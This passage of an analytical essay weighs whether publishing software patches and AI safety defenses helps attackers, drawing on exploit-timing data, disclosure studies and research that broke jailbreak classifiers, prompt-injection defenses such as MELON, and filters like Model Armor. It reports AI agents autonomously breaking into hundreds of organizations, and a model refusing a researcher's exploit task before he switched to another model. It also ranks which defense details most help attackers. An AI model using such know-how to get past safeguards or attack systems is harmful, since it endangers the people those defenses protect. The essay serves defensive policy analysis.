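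The next morning, hundreds of agents began attacking other organizations and broke into 11 of them in 26 seconds. By the end of September 2, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did most of the tasks autonomously, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files the attacker left exposed, also describes AI-assisted work at every stage, from studying the flaws to retrying failed attacks.

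It is hard to tell how much the patch itself contributed, because the attacker also had the advisory and searched the internet for public exploit code. The attacker waited four days before starting and then needed less than four hours, so an organization that installed the patch within those four days was safe from this attack.

Breaking into a PaperCut server also didn't always give the attacker control of the wider network. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrative control of the network at only 12 organizations, about 3% of those identified. This is partly because the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in, so the other organizations may not all have been well protected. In at least one case, though, a firewall in front of the server stopped the attack completely.

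Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who had an AI system find targets, collect exploit tools and start attacks on its own. But the confirmed damage came from attacks the person carried out by hand.

### When a rumor is enough

In every test so far, the system had a patch or a description of the flaw. But Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, found in August 2026 that an attacker may need much less.

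The flaw was in a web library for OCaml. According to OCaml Security Advisories' *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the maintainers received the report on August 11, published a proposed patch for discussion on August 14 and released the fixed version on August 20. In the past, attackers normally took a few days to try to exploit a flaw after such a discussion began, so releasing the fix within a week or two was reasonable. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that this time, within about ten minutes of the discussion starting, a website began receiving requests of the kind that could exploit the flaw. Users who waited for the official release got the fix six days later.

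Madhavapeddy then tried to find the exploit with his own AI agents. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro and succeeded "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could therefore have attacked systems well before the patch was public.

If a hint is enough for attackers to find a flaw, withholding the details of a patch protects users less. A company gives a hint just by announcing a security update for a particular feature. During an embargo, anyone told about the flaw early can also let a hint slip. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy considers the current pace incompatible with existing embargo practices in open-source software.

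Naming the attack class in a remediation record also gives attackers a hint. But an attacker who knows the name of a jailbreak technique can't examine a closed model the way an AI agent can read an open-source library's code and test its guesses against a copy.

Madhavapeddy's experiment is also limited evidence. It involved one flaw in a library whose code is public, and the person directing the agents knew the software well. It also didn't test whether the agents could find the flaw without a hint. If they could have, the hint contributed little, and secrecy about the patch would protect users even less than the experiment suggests. The ten-minute figure is only suggestive, because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites.

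### The same tools in defenders' hands

A defender can learn from a patch as quickly as an attacker can. Pu and colleagues point out that reproducing a flaw helps a company determine which versions of its software are vulnerable and which patches are most urgent. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues suggested that software companies could use automatically generated exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. *FORGE* uses agents that both exploit a flaw and write rules for detecting attacks on it.

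Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a system called CodeMender to fix them automatically. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products, argues that developers will build these abilities into their work, eventually making code harder to exploit than ever. He expects a "critical window of risk" before then.

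A fix doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. Linux patches often take dozens of days to get from the main kernel into the versions that people use, such as Ubuntu and Android, and some take more than half a year. Attackers can read the patch throughout that time. An agent that takes 19 minutes to work out from a patch how to crash unpatched software saves an attacker days of work, but a defender who saves the same amount of time may still have to wait for a supplier to release the patch.

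Maintainers are also struggling with the number of flaws that AI finds. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the latest month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. He uses AI to sort the reports and draft fixes, but reviewing them still takes a huge amount of his time. GitHub now needs three or four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so he has had to release fixes before the numbers arrive.

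## What time-to-exploit figures show

An attacker who studies a patch can often work out the flaw it fixes, but that doesn't show how often attackers do this or how many more attacks users face because a patch came out. Time-to-exploit has fallen from about two months to less than zero since 2018. This is weak evidence about the effect of patches, although it seems to be the statistic that most strongly supports the worry that they help attackers. Other data bear on the question more directly.

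### Mandiant's series

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, measures time-to-exploit as the mean number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. A first attack ten days after the patch counts as 10, and one ten days before it counts as −10. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

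| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

The sample contains only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. For 2023, it includes 138 flaws, all disclosed that year. Of these, 97 were zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch existed, and 41 were n-days, which they first exploited afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum).

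Time-to-exploit figures leave out flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its catalog of known exploited flaws for every 100 new flaws published (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) gives a much higher estimate of about 15%. Either way, time-to-exploit can't show how likely it is that publishing a fix will lead to an attack. If a company publishes 100 patches and attackers ignore 98 of the flaws, only the other two count toward the mean time-to-exploit.

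Time-to-exploit figures also count each flaw once, however much harm it does. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* describes a set of 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others accounted for a few dozen each.

The dates are also approximate because, CPO Magazine reports, victims and security companies often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter. Mandiant therefore regards its figures as conservative, since the first attack may have come earlier than the first reported one.

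### Why a negative mean is weak evidence

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, three of them 60 days before the patch and seven of them 15 days after it. The mean is (3 × −60 + 7 × 15) / 10 = −7.5 days, close to Mandiant's estimate for 2025. The mean is negative even though defenders had 15 days to install the patch for seven of the ten flaws.

The other three flaws make the mean negative because they were attacked before their patches came out, so the first attackers didn't need the patches. If anything, these flaws count against the premise that attackers would not otherwise have had the knowledge, and earlier patches would have left users better off.

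The mean can also fall without any attacker getting faster. According to SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year*, the ratio of n-days to zero-days in Mandiant's data went from 4:6 in 2020–22 to 3:7 in 2023. If attackers always exploited n-days 40 days after the patch and zero-days 10 days before it, that change alone would lower the mean from 10 days to 5. Mandiant attributes the change partly to better detection of zero-days, which lowers the mean even if attackers do nothing new.

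The change after 2023 is harder to explain. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a yearly rise in zero-days can't alone explain why the mean time-to-exploit turned negative. Attackers may have started exploiting zero-days earlier, moved faster on n-days, or exploited fewer n-days. These explanations have very different implications for publishing fixes, and the mean alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

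Time-to-exploit could also understate the harm from patches, because Mandiant records only the first attack on each flaw. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Those three may have learned from the patch, or from traces of the earlier attacks. Under Mandiant's method, the flaw counts as a zero-day and the later groups don't affect the mean.

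### When attackers reach n-days

A better figure for this question is how many n-days attackers first exploit on each day after the patch. If attackers learn a lot from patches, first attacks should cluster soon after release.

CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of 2023's 41 n-days (about 5) within a day of the flaw becoming known, 29% (about 12) within a week and 56% (about 23) within a month. Only two took longer than six months, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter did. Defenders therefore had more than a week before exploitation for 71% of the n-days and more than a month for 44%, although the overall mean time-to-exploit that year was five days.

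This bunching has several possible explanations. Attackers may have studied the patch, the advisory that came with it, or both. Some may already have had an exploit and hurried to use it before people installed the fix. SC Media reports that Mandiant found no link between time-to-exploit and the publication of exploit code, which suggests that published exploit code isn't the main explanation.

The sample is also biased toward quick attacks. It includes only flaws disclosed in 2023, and Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, so the analysis omits any of those flaws that attackers first exploited after that.

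VulnCheck's catalog avoids this problem because it groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, however old the flaws are. The 2025 figures below come from its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
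| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share in the top row was 23.6% in 2024, rose to 28.96% in 2025 and fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, without the steady trend that Mandiant's series might suggest. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 120 days in 2025, while Mandiant estimated a mean of −7 days for the same year. Both figures can be right because they cover different flaws, are measured from different starting points and use different kinds of average.

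VulnCheck measures from the date a flaw's CVE entry is published, which it uses as a proxy for when defenders learn of the flaw. The patch may have come out earlier. The maintainer of rclone, for example, has had to release fixes while waiting weeks for CVE numbers. An attack during such a wait would be counted in the table's top row even if the attacker had worked from the patch. VulnCheck warns that not every flaw exploited on the day of publication is a zero-day.

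The second row is probably the most informative. Attackers first exploited 80 flaws in that window in all of 2025, and 75 in six months of 2026. Among flaws outside the top row, the share exploited within 31 days rose from 13% to 20%. This is what we would expect if announcements and patches had become more useful to attackers, perhaps because AI now helps attackers use them.

But it is a single half-year, and VulnCheck's other counts point the other way. When it grouped flaws by publication date, about 200 of those from the first half of 2026 had been exploited before publication or within 31 days after it, roughly the same as in the 2024 and 2025 groups. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, so the share that attackers exploited this early fell. Rapid7 (2026) looked only at severe, newly disclosed flaws, but found that the number with confirmed exploitation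 rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The trend seems to depend heavily on which flaws one counts.

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI. By its July 2026 report, it had confirmed real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. That rate could rise, because many of these flaws were new and evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear. The data also predate the PaperCut attacks of August and September.

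That count leaves out most of the flaws that AI has found. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in widely used software. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. The low rate therefore can't show what attackers would do if the remaining findings became public.

### How slowly defenders patch

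The second premise of the argument for secrecy is that attackers can use what they learn before everyone exposed has protection. There is good evidence for this in software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws known to be exploited. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with these flaws. In 2025, the organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

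Other sources give very different medians. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median at 9 days, even though Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied patching data for Verizon's report. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws and 107 days to patch others.

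These figures differ mostly because the sources start and stop counting at different points. Suppose researchers disclose a flaw on day 0, and a company's scanner finds it on ten servers on day 44. The company patches nine servers on day 53 and the last one on day 87. The typical server was patched 9 days after detection, but patching all ten took until 43 days after detection, or 87 days after disclosure. Qualys measures from detection to closure, and Verizon seems to stop counting only when an organization has finished dealing with the flaw. Moody's counts from disclosure.

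The medians also differ in how they count unfixed flaws. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so Verizon's 43-day median presumably leaves out the unfixed ones. Moody's describes its 87 days as the point at which half of the flaws were still open, so its median appears to include them. Its data, from the ratings company Bitsight, date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

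The share of flaws still open on a given day is more useful than these medians for comparing defenders with attackers. In Verizon's data, 60–70% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, according to Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026). Abbasi gives 35% still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, with about 9% open long term. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers had exploited 29% of n-days within a week and 56% within a month. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, since CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, but attackers clearly find plenty of unpatched systems.

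Qualys's median held steady at 9 days while the number of cases involving flaws in CISA's catalog grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, so defenders have not become lazier. Abbasi concludes that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells, but the growth in workload is a plausible explanation despite that commercial interest.

Attackers also keep using old flaws. Schneier's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as finding that attackers have the most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure. Zafran reports that 80% of the flaws under near-constant attack in Verizon's data received their CVE numbers before 2024. Withholding the details of a patch for 30 or even 90 days would make little difference to attacks on flaws that old.

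### Studies of disclosure and attacks

These figures don't show how many attacks would have happened without publication. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing attacks on the same flaws before and after disclosure, or attacks on flaws that became public in different ways.

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study the two published in 2012. They used data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. They started with known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched download records from 2008 to 2011 for the first appearance of each file. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

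They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had known were zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. A few flaws exploited that long before disclosure can easily move Mandiant's mean. In a sample of 138, changing one flaw from 0 to −312 days lowers the mean by more than two days.

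Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. They measured this by counting new malicious files, and recorded between 183 and 85,000 more of them each day. They think the most likely reason is that other attackers copied exploits that had already worked.

That is strong evidence that many more attackers use a flaw once it is public, but weaker evidence about the effect of patches. Disclosure can bring a patch, an advisory, press coverage and antivirus signatures at around the same time, and the study had no similar group of flaws that stayed secret for comparison. Attackers who copied a working exploit also did not need to study the patch. And some of the original attackers may have limited their attacks to avoid detection, then used the exploit freely once the flaw was public.

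*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) did have a comparison group. The researchers used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that exist only to record attacks. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with one. The researchers compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next.

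| Change in a flaw's status | Estimated change in attacks per computer per day | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret to public, without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| Public to patched | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Secret to public and patched at once | +0.25 | 0.20 |

The last row most closely resembles publishing a verified defense for a weakness that outsiders don't know about. The estimated increase is small compared with its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. It also comes entirely from the first of eight comparisons, when attacks on the secret flaws happened to fall sharply. The other seven average slightly below zero. Similarly, nearly all of the estimate for publishing without a patch comes from the first three comparisons.

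The timing of first attacks is better evidence for the worry. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw became public with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang conclude that patches contain information that helps attackers build exploits faster. They add that attackers would have little reason to use the information unless they expected many people to delay installing the patch.

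The gap between 16 and 40 days could have other causes. Patches weren't assigned to flaws at random, and vendors may have had patches ready for the flaws that most interested attackers. Attackers exploited only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so a few unusual cases could have changed the averages. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at particular organizations, and they record attempts without showing how many would have succeeded against a real company. The direction of the effect also depends on the method. In one of the study's regressions, patched flaws received more attacks than public flaws without a patch, but a model that accounted for elapsed time gave the opposite result.

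*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper. Mitra and Ransbotham matched the alerts to a national database of flaws. They then compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had first told vendors or security companies.

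Full disclosure led attacks to spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and ended sooner. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that full disclosure also made defenders act faster, so attackers gave up earlier. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

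Their result suggests that disclosure policy mostly changes when attacks happen. However, the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, and those who chose full disclosure may have found different kinds of flaws. The alerts came from a security company's clients, who probably responded faster than most firms, and an alert doesn't mean an attack succeeded. Every flaw in the comparison eventually became public, so the study can't show how many attacks permanent secrecy would have prevented.

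Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suspect that attackers choose times when security staff are overloaded. If so, early publication may harm defenders more in 2026 than it did in 2006, because they have many more flaws to deal with.

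## What attackers learn from a published AI defense

A published AI defense usually reveals less to attackers than a software patch does, although the first premise of the argument for secrecy depends on the two being equally revealing. The changed code in a patch often shows where the flaw was, and AI agents can now do much of the work of finding it. A description of a defense is a poorer guide to the weakness. But attackers also need less help with an AI defense, since they can usually test it by sending it requests.

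### How an AI defense differs from a patch

The patch in the username example added an exact rule that anyone could read, and it removed the flaw.

A safety classifier learns from examples and contains no such rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a written account of the kinds of content the model may and may not provide. Developers use the constitution to generate large amounts of artificial training data, then train one classifier to check requests and another to check the model's answers. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution, generate more data and train again.

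This training produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that block a particular attack. An attacker would learn little by comparing the numbers before and after an update. Running both versions on the same requests would be more informative, because any request that only the new version blocks is a clue to what the developer was worried about. Attackers can do a crude version of this with a closed model by saving a set of prompts and sending them again after an update.

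A classifier also leaves the original weakness in place, since the model behind it might still answer the request. Retraining the model can also fail to remove the weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three defenses that retrain models on known attacks, and their own attacks succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. They also tested defenses that add protective instructions to the model's prompt, and the same kinds of attack worked with or without those instructions.

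These defenses only lower attackers' odds of success, so what attackers learn from a remediation record may still help them against a model that has the defense. What they learn from a software patch doesn't help them against a system that has installed it.

### Learning from the live system

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense it targets, but attackers can get that knowledge without a publication. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that someone can learn where a defense works and where it fails by reading the replies and revising each attempt. This doesn't require access to the model's internals.

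Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, based on how many bits of information each reply reveals. If a reply reveals at most *I* bits and the attacker accepts a probability *ε* of failure, the attacker needs at least log₂(1/*ε*) / *I* queries. For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/*ε*) is about 6.6, so an attacker who learns 0.01 bits from each reply needs at least about 660 queries, and one who learns 0.1 bits needs at least about 66.

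In tests of the formula on seven language models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its reasoning. Attackers who kept rewording a request without learning from the replies needed far more queries.

The formula assumes the defense stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who closes accounts or retrains a classifier during the attack. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the exact query counts may not apply to current ones. But the differences between the three conditions are so large that what a live service shows its users could easily matter more than what its developer publishes about the defense.

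Attackers may be able to tell which defense a service uses by comparing its replies to repeated queries. *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defenses against copying a model by training another one on its answers, suggests this but doesn't test it. If the method also works for safety classifiers, the "type of defense" field in a remediation record saves attackers some time but doesn't tell them anything they couldn't find out themselves.

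### What attackers gain from knowing that a defense exists

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) studied the smallest disclosure a developer can make, which is whether a model has a defense at all. They used image classifiers because researchers have spent a decade publishing attacks and defenses for them. The attacks make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice.

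The attacker in this study can't experiment on the target, so the attacker prepares the altered images on a stand-in model and hopes they also fool the target. The attacker must choose between an ordinary stand-in and one with a defense. The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 models, 18 of which served as stand-ins and the rest as targets. They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories).

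The table shows the average share of images that the targets got wrong.

| Images and stand-in | Target without a defense | Target with a defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary stand-in | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended stand-in | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary stand-in | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, defended stand-in | 31.3% | 32.3% |

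Attacks worked better when the stand-in matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on an undefended stand-in raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while those built on a defended one raised it by 8.1. Fenaux and colleagues found that the defended stand-in's advantage held on average even when the target had a different defense. The strength of the stand-in's defense also made little difference. An older study, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), likewise found that attacks designed for one defense carried over to several others. A published defense may therefore help attackers against models that don't use it.

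But the 3.2 figure compares a right guess with a wrong one, and an attacker who doesn't know the defense can still guess. To measure how much the information itself helps, Fenaux and colleagues compared a game in which the attacker and defender choose at the same time with one in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice.

For example, in one of the nine attacks on ImageNet, if the attacker always prepares for a defended model, the defender does slightly better by leaving the model undefended, which gets 34.8% of images wrong instead of 36.4%. But if the defender always did this, the attacker would prepare for an undefended model instead, and the error rate would rise to 58.2%. The defender's best secret strategy is to leave the model undefended at random about 22% of the time, which gives an average error rate of 36.07%. If the defender's choice is public, the best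 option is to defend the model, which gives an error rate of 36.41%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Knowing about the defense helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases across both image collections. In those cases, the average gain was 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, and the largest was 1.04. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or about two extra errors in 1,000 images.

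Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing even this much can make a model less secure. Their results support that, but the effect is tiny and exists only because the defender could otherwise leave the model undefended some of the time. AI developers are unlikely to switch off a biology classifier for one request in five just to be unpredictable. They could instead switch at random between several good defenses. The researchers suspect that secrecy would help more in that case, but they didn't test it.

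It is hard to say whether the study overstates or understates the effect for language models. It may overstate the effect because its attackers cannot learn from the target's replies, so advance information should matter more to them than to someone who can send a chatbot hundreds of prompts. Large AI companies also say publicly that they have safeguards, which is the fact the study's defenders hide. But the study may understate the effect because a remediation record contains much more than that one fact.

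### Published defenses that failed

Researchers have repeatedly broken published AI defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all 13 defenses they chose. Nasr and colleagues beat all 12 language-model defenses they tested. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although the original evaluations of most had found that almost no attacks succeeded.

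Tramèr and colleagues started by reading each paper, looking for reasons the defense might fail, and they studied the source code of all 13 defenses. Someone who wanted to attack a real system could have done the same.

The other reading is that the defenses never worked and publishing them let someone notice. Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the 13 defenses gave no real protection, because the defended classifiers did no better under attack than a baseline model. Similarly, the seven defenses that failed in 2018 all relied on the same effect, which made standard attacks fail without making the classifier any harder to fool. The two defenses that didn't rely on this effect held up better, although they were also published.

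The earlier studies can't show how much the publications helped, because the researchers also had the models' weights. That was a fair test, since the defenses were claimed to withstand attackers with full access, but it doesn't show what someone could do with only a written description. Finding that out requires comparing attackers who know about a defense with attackers who don't.

Nasr and colleagues compared attacks made with and without knowledge of a defense called MELON, which protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing about a hidden prompt, so secrecy ought to matter more for it than for most defenses. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code. That is a large benefit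 to the attacker, whose failures fell from 24% to 5%. But MELON stopped only about a quarter of attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about it, so its users had little protection to lose.

The same study tested attacks on a proprietary filter, Google's Model Armor, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attackers could see the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which many real attackers couldn't. The result shows that keeping a filter's design secret doesn't protect it if attackers can see its scores, but it provides little evidence about filters that hide both.

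*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail for keeping customer-service agents to their intended tasks, which compares requests with lists of what each agent should and shouldn't do. In an experiment at Uber, several AI models played the attacker with different amounts of information. Some knew only the general architecture, others knew the exact model and the structure of its prompt, and others had the full list of allowed requests.

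The list helped attackers most, while knowing the exact model didn't help those who already knew the guardrail existed. Even when the most capable attacker had the list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of its attacks, compared with at least 90% in the other conditions. These attackers were weaker than determined criminals would be, because the AI models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attacks. Pal and colleagues published the lists for four test agents but withheld Uber's production prompt, partly for security reasons.

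Attackers have also needed skill to use published code. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best AI agent broke 18 of 24 image defenses that resembled homework exercises, but only 9 of 51 in the code that researchers had released. AI agents have improved so much since then that the second figure is probably out of date. If so, published code now helps many people who couldn't have used it before.

Most of these defenses came from research papers, and a large company's safeguards may be much stronger. Anthropic published the general design of its classifiers in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described several principles behind a newer version, such as judging an answer in the context of the conversation and running the more compute-intensive checks only on suspicious exchanges. FAR.AI later ran a random search and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. This shows that a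 company can publish the principles of its defenses without making them easy to beat, but it doesn't prove that publication was harmless, because the search wasn't tailored to Anthropic's design.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it operates. They are less dismissive of this practice than security experts often are, but they object to relying on it. Secrecy can give developers false confidence, and it deprives them of outside criticism that would have made the system stronger.

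The benefit lasts only until attackers work out what they need to know. That may not take long if an AI service answers unlimited questions. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attacks that adapted to the replies needed at most about a thousand queries. An attacker could send that many in an afternoon unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

Some companies run language models on customers' own devices and disguise the weights so that nobody can use them to prepare attacks. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tested whether this protection works. A simple attempt to use the disguised weights failed, but a better one recovered them so well that attacks became 1.45 times as effective as attacks without the weights. With full access to the weights, attacks were 1.46 times as effective.

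Secrecy can also work well. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a small regression model by someone who didn't have its training data or know its starting assumptions. Weak attacks worked about as well without this information as with it, but stronger ones worked much worse without it. No attack succeeded when the attacker tried to control the model's whole range of predictions rather than just the average. That model is very different from a chatbot, though, and the attacker couldn't learn by trial and error.

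Hall and colleagues use the history of anonymized data to show the value of scrutiny. Organizations once thought they could safely publish personal records after removing people's names. Around the 2000s, researchers identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. These attacks persuaded organizations to take the risk more seriously, and researchers developed more rigorous ways to protect privacy. If the researchers had kept quiet, more organizations would probably have published data they wrongly believed was safe.

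Studies that broke AI defenses have also led to repairs in at least some cases. For example, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks a published defense against jailbreaks and then rebuilds it. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that withholding their findings would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would have kept relying on defenses that only looked strong.

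Publishing a defense doesn't guarantee scrutiny, however. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's point that open-source code is more secure only if people actually study it and developers fix what they find. A small company's remediation record may attract attackers but no reviewers. A company can also get scrutiny without publishing, by giving outside testers the details of its defenses in private. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human testers those details.

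Hall and colleagues also warn against applying software's disclosure rules to AI. Many AI systems learn by maximizing a numerical score, and people who know how the score works can do well on it without doing what the developer wanted. Publishing the full details can therefore make such a system less useful. The researchers see no good equivalent in computer security. Safety classifiers seem to have this problem, since an attacker who knows exactly how a classifier scores requests can try to write ones that it rates as harmless.

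### Which details help attackers most

None of these experiments compared every kind of detail on the same defense, so the ranking below, from most to least useful to attackers, involves some guesswork.

| Detail | What an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks that still work | Use them immediately |
| Weights | Test attacks in private, without limit |
| Training data and written rules | Look for gaps, or build a stand-in |
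| Blocking threshold | Tell how close an attempt came, if scores are visible |
| General principle | Choose where to start |

Prompts that still get past a defense are the most dangerous detail to publish, because using them takes no skill. Precise descriptions of those prompts are also dangerous, but less so. The share of attacks that succeed is much safer to publish, because an attacker who knows it still has to find the ones that work.

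The classifier's weights are nearly as useful, and a skilled attacker might prefer them. Besides testing prompts in private, someone with a copy can study how the classifier reacts internally. The on-device experiment suggests this makes attacks roughly one and a half times as effective. The advantage could be greater against a closed service that limits how often people can try prompts.

Training data and rules come next, mainly because of the Uber result. Attackers who have a list of what a system accepts know what a harmful request has to look like to get through. They could also use training examples to find attacks the developer didn't think of and to train a stand-in for the real classifier. But rules vary a lot in detail, and a broad list of forbidden topics should help attackers much less than the exact text that a classifier checks requests against. Anthropic publishes a list of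 what its classifiers block, and honest users need some information of this kind to know what they can ask.

A threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks a request. Knowing it is almost useless to an attacker who can't see the scores. If the service shows them, attackers can tell whether each change to a prompt brings them closer to success, and can find the threshold by noticing which requests get blocked. Developers should therefore worry more about showing live scores than about publishing the threshold.

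The general principle of a defense usually helps attackers least. They can often guess it, and in the Uber experiment, learning the exact model added nothing. MELON is an exception, because part of its protection came from attackers not knowing how it worked. If publishing the principle would ruin a defense, its developer has good reason to keep the principle private for now, but looking for another defense matters more.

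Other developers, by contrast, can use the principle without anyone else's weights or a collection of working jailbreaks. A company that learns to check answers in the context of the whole conversation can build its own classifier with its own training data. Other companies' training examples would also help, but these are harder to share safely.

### What "verified" is worth

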